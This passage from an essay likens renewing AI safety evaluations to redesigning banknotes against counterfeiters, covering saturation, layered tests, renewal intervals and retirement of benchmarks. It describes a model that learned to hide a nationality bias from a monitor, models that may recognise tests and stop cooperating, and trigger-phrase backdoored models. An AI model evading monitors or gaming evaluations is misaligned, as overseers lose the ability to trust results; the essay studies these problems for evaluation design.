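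Dropping the square root moved about four-fifths of the benchmarks to a different category but changed their ranking little. The link between age and saturation is therefore probably more reliable than the figure of 29 out of 60. Most of these benchmarks measure general ability rather than safety.

A saturated test loses its value for the next decision because it can't show how much further the next model goes. This holds even if the test hasn't failed, in the sense that a biology test every model passes has correctly shown that every model can do the biology. The premise leaves open how quickly detectors wear out. Some last a long time, since people still reject fake notes for lacking raised ink. AI tests seem to wear out faster. Stanford's AI Index, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), warned that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years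 are saturated in months".

Replacement has worked for some evaluations. OpenAI's rebuilt ExploitBench again showed differences between its models, after the old version had produced a perfect score that could not be interpreted. *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*, an essay on the University of Oxford's computer science website, describes a public challenge in which entrants raised their scores on a safety metric without building safer tools. The organizers changed the metric for the next year's challenge.

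But a replacement can be no better than what it replaces, as Canada learned with the $10 note it issued in 2001. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) argues that evaluations must allow for AI systems that understand their circumstances and reason strategically. New questions don't help if a model recognizes the format of the test. The second premise therefore holds only if the new test fixes whatever made the old one fail. A schedule doesn't ensure this, because evaluators can produce a new test on time without working out why the old one failed.

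The case for planning is stronger, because without a plan renewal often doesn't happen. For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. One estimated an expiration date for every dataset he published and treated development as a recurring cost. The other four had never updated their benchmarks and had no plans to. They cited the expense and the lack of incentives, and one had given up on maintenance because he couldn't tell whether anyone was using his benchmark. The sample is too small, and drawn too heavily from the researchers' own contacts, to show how common this is, but the interviewees' reasons probably apply widely. Even so, a plan doesn't remove those obstacles. The US Treasury had a goal of redesigning notes every seven to ten years and missed it by more than a decade.

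### Premises 3 and 4: layers and outside checks

An evaluator can combine written questions, simulated tasks and tools that examine a model's internal activity, much as an issuer combines a watermark with raised ink. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, FAR.AI's Deception Team (2026) argues for the internal tools on the grounds that, without reliable ways to detect deception, nobody can trust an evaluation to show what a model is really disposed to do.

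Like the features on a note, layers of tests help only to the extent that they fail in different cases. If two tests each catch 80 percent of dangerous tendencies but both miss the same 12 percent, the second catches only 40 percent of what the first misses, half of what its own score suggests. Evaluators can measure this overlap only if they have some models whose tendencies they already know, which is a problem under premise 5.

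Training can also make a layer less effective. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to summarize loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the final decision. They deliberately rewarded the model for favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavored applicants in more critical language, so the bias continued and the monitor missed it. Developers can keep a layer effective for longer by keeping its results out of training and using it only for a final check, but they then lose a convenient way to fix the failures it finds.

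Outside checks gave banknotes much of their protection, because a fake is checked again each time it changes hands. AI models also have outside testers. SecureBio, for example, found that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused certain dangerous requests, and OpenAI then changed it. But outside testers usually need the developer's cooperation to examine an unreleased model and can't stop its release, whereas a cashier can examine a note without anyone's permission and refuse a bad one.

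In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation organization METR, says that testers have to stay on good terms with the companies because access is voluntary. Some testers told Axios that they now get days of access instead of weeks, often through a single connection that they share with other testers and that limits how many requests they can send. This weakens the fourth premise as a description of current practice. It is also a reason to give outsiders a right of access, since their checks would be worth more if they didn't fear losing access.

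### Premise 5: whether evaluations are like banknotes

An issuer knows which notes are genuine because it printed them. It can mix real notes with known fakes and count the mistakes people make in telling them apart, as the Dutch and German central banks did. Reid's *Countering Counterfeiting* describes analysts who take the role of counterfeiters and make simulated fakes, in a laboratory, of designs that nobody has forged yet.

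Nobody has a comparable set of AI models with known values. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain the difficulty for strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to create a false belief to achieve some outcome. Testing a deception detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label deceptive or honest. But a misleading answer may be a trained reflex rather than a plan. A model playing a deceptive character may only be following instructions. A prompt that seems to make a model lie may instead have changed what it believes, in which case its false statement is honest.

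The closest thing in AI to a laboratory-made fake banknote is a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. Smith and colleagues consider this approach promising but doubt that it solves the problem. A model that misbehaves only in response to a certain trigger phrase may have learned only a conditioned response. A detector that catches it might still miss a model that has developed a hidden aim on its own.

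Tests of ability suffer less from this problem, since a program either breaks into the target computer or doesn't. But Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish lower bounds on what a model can do but not upper bounds. A model may fail a test that it would have passed if the testers had used a different prompt or different tools.

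Issuers also get useful feedback when a check fails, because bank machines eventually catch many of the fakes that the public missed. AI developers may never learn of a model's failures. A user who gets dangerous help has no reason to report it, and a subtle flaw that a model inserted in a program can look like an ordinary mistake. Developers can study their users' conversations, though, and people who worked in industry told Li and colleagues that their companies kept adapting their internal evaluations using user logs and feedback. But those companies rarely share these evaluations, and the builders of public benchmarks don't see the logs.

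Another difference is that AI developers control the model being tested. They can run an evaluation thousands of times and adjust the model after each result, while counterfeiters are outsiders who learn little when a cashier turns down a note. Goodfellow and colleagues did something close to this with their two networks. They used the police network's judgments to work out exactly how to adjust the counterfeiting network, and in theory the contest ends with the police network doing no better than guessing. An evaluation that developers train against could therefore lose its value much faster than a watermark.

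The same control also lets developers try to remove a dangerous tendency from the model itself, whereas a banknote issuer cannot make counterfeiters honest. Whether developers do this or only raise the model's score depends partly on their incentives, which San Joaquin and colleagues think are poor. They argue that AI companies have little reason to retire benchmarks that make their models look good, and cite Meta's tuning of Llama 4 for conversational benchmarks.

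The model's own role in this is unclear. *Evaluation as a cooperation enabling tool*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that many evaluations work only because the one being tested cooperates, as a job applicant does. It conjectures that as AI systems become more strategic and more aware of being tested, they will stop cooperating when they have nothing to gain. If so, evaluators will have a harder job, more like that of banknote designers, who can't rely on counterfeiters to cooperate.

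Banknotes and AI models also differ greatly in how much error is acceptable. In 2025 people found 14 fakes for every million genuine euro notes, and the currency was fine. A model that failed dangerously at that rate while handling a million tasks a day would fail dangerously 14 times a day. To be 95 percent confident that the rate was no higher, an evaluator would need about 214,000 runs without a failure. Evaluators can do that with short questions, but hardly with tasks that take hours. The calculation also assumes that the test tasks are a fair sample of the real ones.

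An evaluation is not the only barrier between a failure and a disaster, however. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, breaks the expected loss into three parts:

chance of a failure × chance that the failure causes harm × average severity of the harm

If approval steps and other controls stopped 99 percent of the failures in the example, about one a week would cause harm. That rate might be acceptable for wrongly issued refunds but not for help with a biological weapon. The comparison with banknotes is most misleading for the most severe risks, because a single fake note can't cause a catastrophe.

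The last difference is secrecy. A banknote's public security features protect people only if they know about them, but publishing a test question can spoil it. The developer who dates his datasets told Li and colleagues that a prompt is valid only until someone shares it. Keeping questions private may not be enough. Akhtar and colleagues found that private test sets gave little protection against saturation, but this is weak evidence because only four of their 60 benchmarks were private. MLCommons' *Continuous prompt stewardship* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the consortium keeps the prompts for its AILuminate benchmark private. It would still publish its methods and its rules for retiring prompts so that outsiders could criticize them.

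Together, these differences leave premise 5 reasonably strong for tests of ability but weak for tests of a model's values. Evaluators can check that a new ability test works, but they could replace a values test on schedule every time without knowing whether any version worked.

### What is easier for evaluators

Evaluators have some advantages over banknote issuers. Canada's switch to polymer notes cost about $120 million, mostly for adapting machines. A new set of written questions costs far less and requires no changes to machines.

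Difficult tests can still be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a well-known cybersecurity benchmark, built from serious unpublished software flaws. Each flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000, and EquiStamp would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. One AI company suggested that its model could find new flaws by itself. That would save money, but the test would contain only flaws that such a model can find.

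Evaluators can also repeat a test on old and new models as often as their budget allows, whereas a banknote issuer can't find out how many fakes of this year's note last year's counterfeiters would have made.

Withdrawing a test is also simpler than withdrawing a banknote. Britain still had 356 million paper notes outstanding more than three years after the last of them stopped being legal tender. An evaluator can stop using a test at once and give every available model the new one, although the old scores will remain in articles and advertisements.

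### How often to renew a test

Under the interval rule for banknotes, the best time between redesigns is √(2*K*/*a*), where *K* is the cost of each redesign and *a* is the amount by which annual losses grow each year. Six months is one-twentieth of ten years, so for six months to be the best interval instead, losses would have to grow 20², or 400, times as fast relative to the cost of renewal.

Cheap renewal could account for all of that. In the banknote example, a redesign cost $300 million and annual losses grew by $6 million each year. If losses from an outdated AI test grew at the same rate, renewing it every six months would be best if each renewal cost $750,000. That amount would buy ten unpublished software flaws at the middle of Canal's price range. The table gives the best interval for other combinations.

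| Cost of one renewal | Annual losses grow by $600,000 a year | By $6 million a year | By $60 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $750,000 | 19 months | 6 months | 2 months |
| $3 million | 38 months | 12 months | 4 months |
| $12 million | 76 months | 24 months | 8 months |

The cost of renewing a test is fairly easy to estimate, but the benefit is uncertain, because an outdated test causes a loss only when it leads somebody to make a worse decision. If a company would release the model whatever the result, renewing the test gains nothing. Results can matter at companies that have promised to act on them. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025, committing to evaluate whether their models were approaching dangerous levels of ability.

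The rule also assumes that losses grow smoothly. An AI test is more likely to lose value in jumps, for example when a developer releases a much better model or someone posts the answers online. If nothing changes between two releases, renewing the test twice in that time is no better than renewing it once. Having a new test ready for each major model makes more sense than renewing on fixed dates.

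Release dates may become a less useful guide to when evaluations are due. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* considers models that keep learning while they serve users. Such a model could pass a test in March and behave differently by May without a new release. Evaluators would need to test these models on a frequent schedule or monitor them continuously.

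### Calendars, triggers and reserves for evaluations

Some benchmarks already have fixed renewal schedules. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) advises matching the interval to how fast the subject changes, and gives RealTimeQA and LiveBench as examples of weekly or twice-yearly renewal. With a fixed schedule, anyone can see when an evaluator has missed a date, which matters when the people who should renew a test would prefer to keep it. But the schedule doesn't adjust to what happens between dates, and it can reward evaluators for swapping in new questions that are no better.

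A trigger policy responds to evidence instead. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends that an evaluation's documentation name the events that would require a review, such as saturation, contamination or a change in the model. Naming them in advance makes them harder to ignore. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's weaker commitment, which says it may test more often if progress suggests that its "safety buffer" is no longer adequate. The developer doesn't explain what the buffer is or what determines how often it tests, so outsiders can't tell when it should act.

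MLCommons plans to apply triggers to individual prompts, because in its view renewal "cannot wait for organizational bandwidth or calendar cycles". It will use item response theory, which examiners developed for tests such as the SAT. In a common version of the theory, the chance that a system handles a prompt safely is

1 / (1 + e^(−s(θ − b)))

Here θ is how safe the system is, b is how difficult the prompt is, and s is how sharply the prompt separates safer systems from less safe ones. Suppose one system is half a unit below the prompt's difficulty and another is half a unit above. If s is 2, the first responds safely 27 percent of the time and the second 73 percent. If s has fallen to 0.2, the figures are 47.5 and 52.5 percent, so the prompt barely separates the two systems and is due for replacement. MLCommons also plans to check that new prompts keep all 12 categories of harm covered.

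A score-based trigger for renewing an evaluation will miss a model that behaves well only because it recognizes the test, since its score will be high. Evaluators therefore also need other triggers, such as real incidents or signs that models recognize the test more often.

Any trigger must also leave enough time to respond. The 22 days SecureBio had before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra are too few to design and check a difficult new test. A reserve solves this problem, and the lack of one delayed the US government's new $10 note by six years. MLCommons keeps reserve prompts that it can rotate into AILuminate. It reports that an assessment called BenchRisk gave AILuminate a longevity score of 75 out of 100, against a median of 5 for the 26 benchmarks assessed. BenchRisk based the score on a review of possible failures, not on how long benchmarks have lasted in practice, and MLCommons expects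 AILuminate to degrade.

Reserve tests lose value in storage, as the Swiss reserve notes did. Secrecy keeps the questions out of training data, but models can still improve enough to answer them. Evaluators can check for this by trying the questions on models with downloadable weights, which they can run on their own computers without exposing the questions to a developer.

The three policies work better together. A maximum age would keep evaluators from using a test indefinitely, triggers would bring renewal forward when something changed, and a reserve would let evaluators respond quickly. Srivastava proposes something similar for evidence about a deployed system, in which every result would carry an expiry date and a list of what it depends on, so that a change would invalidate only the related results. For example, if a company let its customer-service agent approve larger refunds, it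 would have to repeat the tests of refund limits but perhaps not those of privacy. Nobody has yet tested whether this leads to better decisions.

### Keeping old tests or retiring them

Old tests are useful as a baseline, because a better score on a new test may only mean that the new test is easier. If evaluators can no longer run the old model on the new test, they can give the new model both tests, which at least shows how it does on the questions its predecessor was given.

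Evaluators can also still learn from a failure on an old safety test, even if the model had every chance to learn the right answers. They learn much less from a pass, because the model may have learned those answers. Developers can therefore keep using old tests to catch models that have become worse, as long as nobody treats a pass as proof of safety.

This applies only if the old test was sound. San Joaquin and colleagues cite a study that found errors in 57 percent of the virology questions it examined in MMLU, a widely used knowledge test. We learn nothing about a model when it fails a question whose answer key is wrong. San Joaquin and colleagues recommend updating a benchmark when the problem is limited, for example by removing leaked questions, and retiring it when the task itself no longer matters.

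The case for retirement rests mainly on how other people use the results. A company can advertise an impressive score on a test that experts have stopped trusting, just as a counterfeiter can spend a copy of an old note that shops still accept. *AILuminate* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, requires anyone who publishes results from a retired version to state that they are "obsolete and should not be used for safety assessment or decision-making". Developers may still use new results from retired versions internally, and researchers may publish them alongside results from the latest version.

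MLCommons can impose this rule because it controls AILuminate. Many other tests have no active owner, and no authority can cancel them as Denmark canceled its old notes. San Joaquin and colleagues suggest that public bodies such as the EU's AI Office publish lists of retired tests, give reasons and alternatives for each, and allow appeals. Researchers and investigators could still get permission to use the old versions. Companies selling models in the EU would have to update their documentation if they had relied on a test that was later listed.
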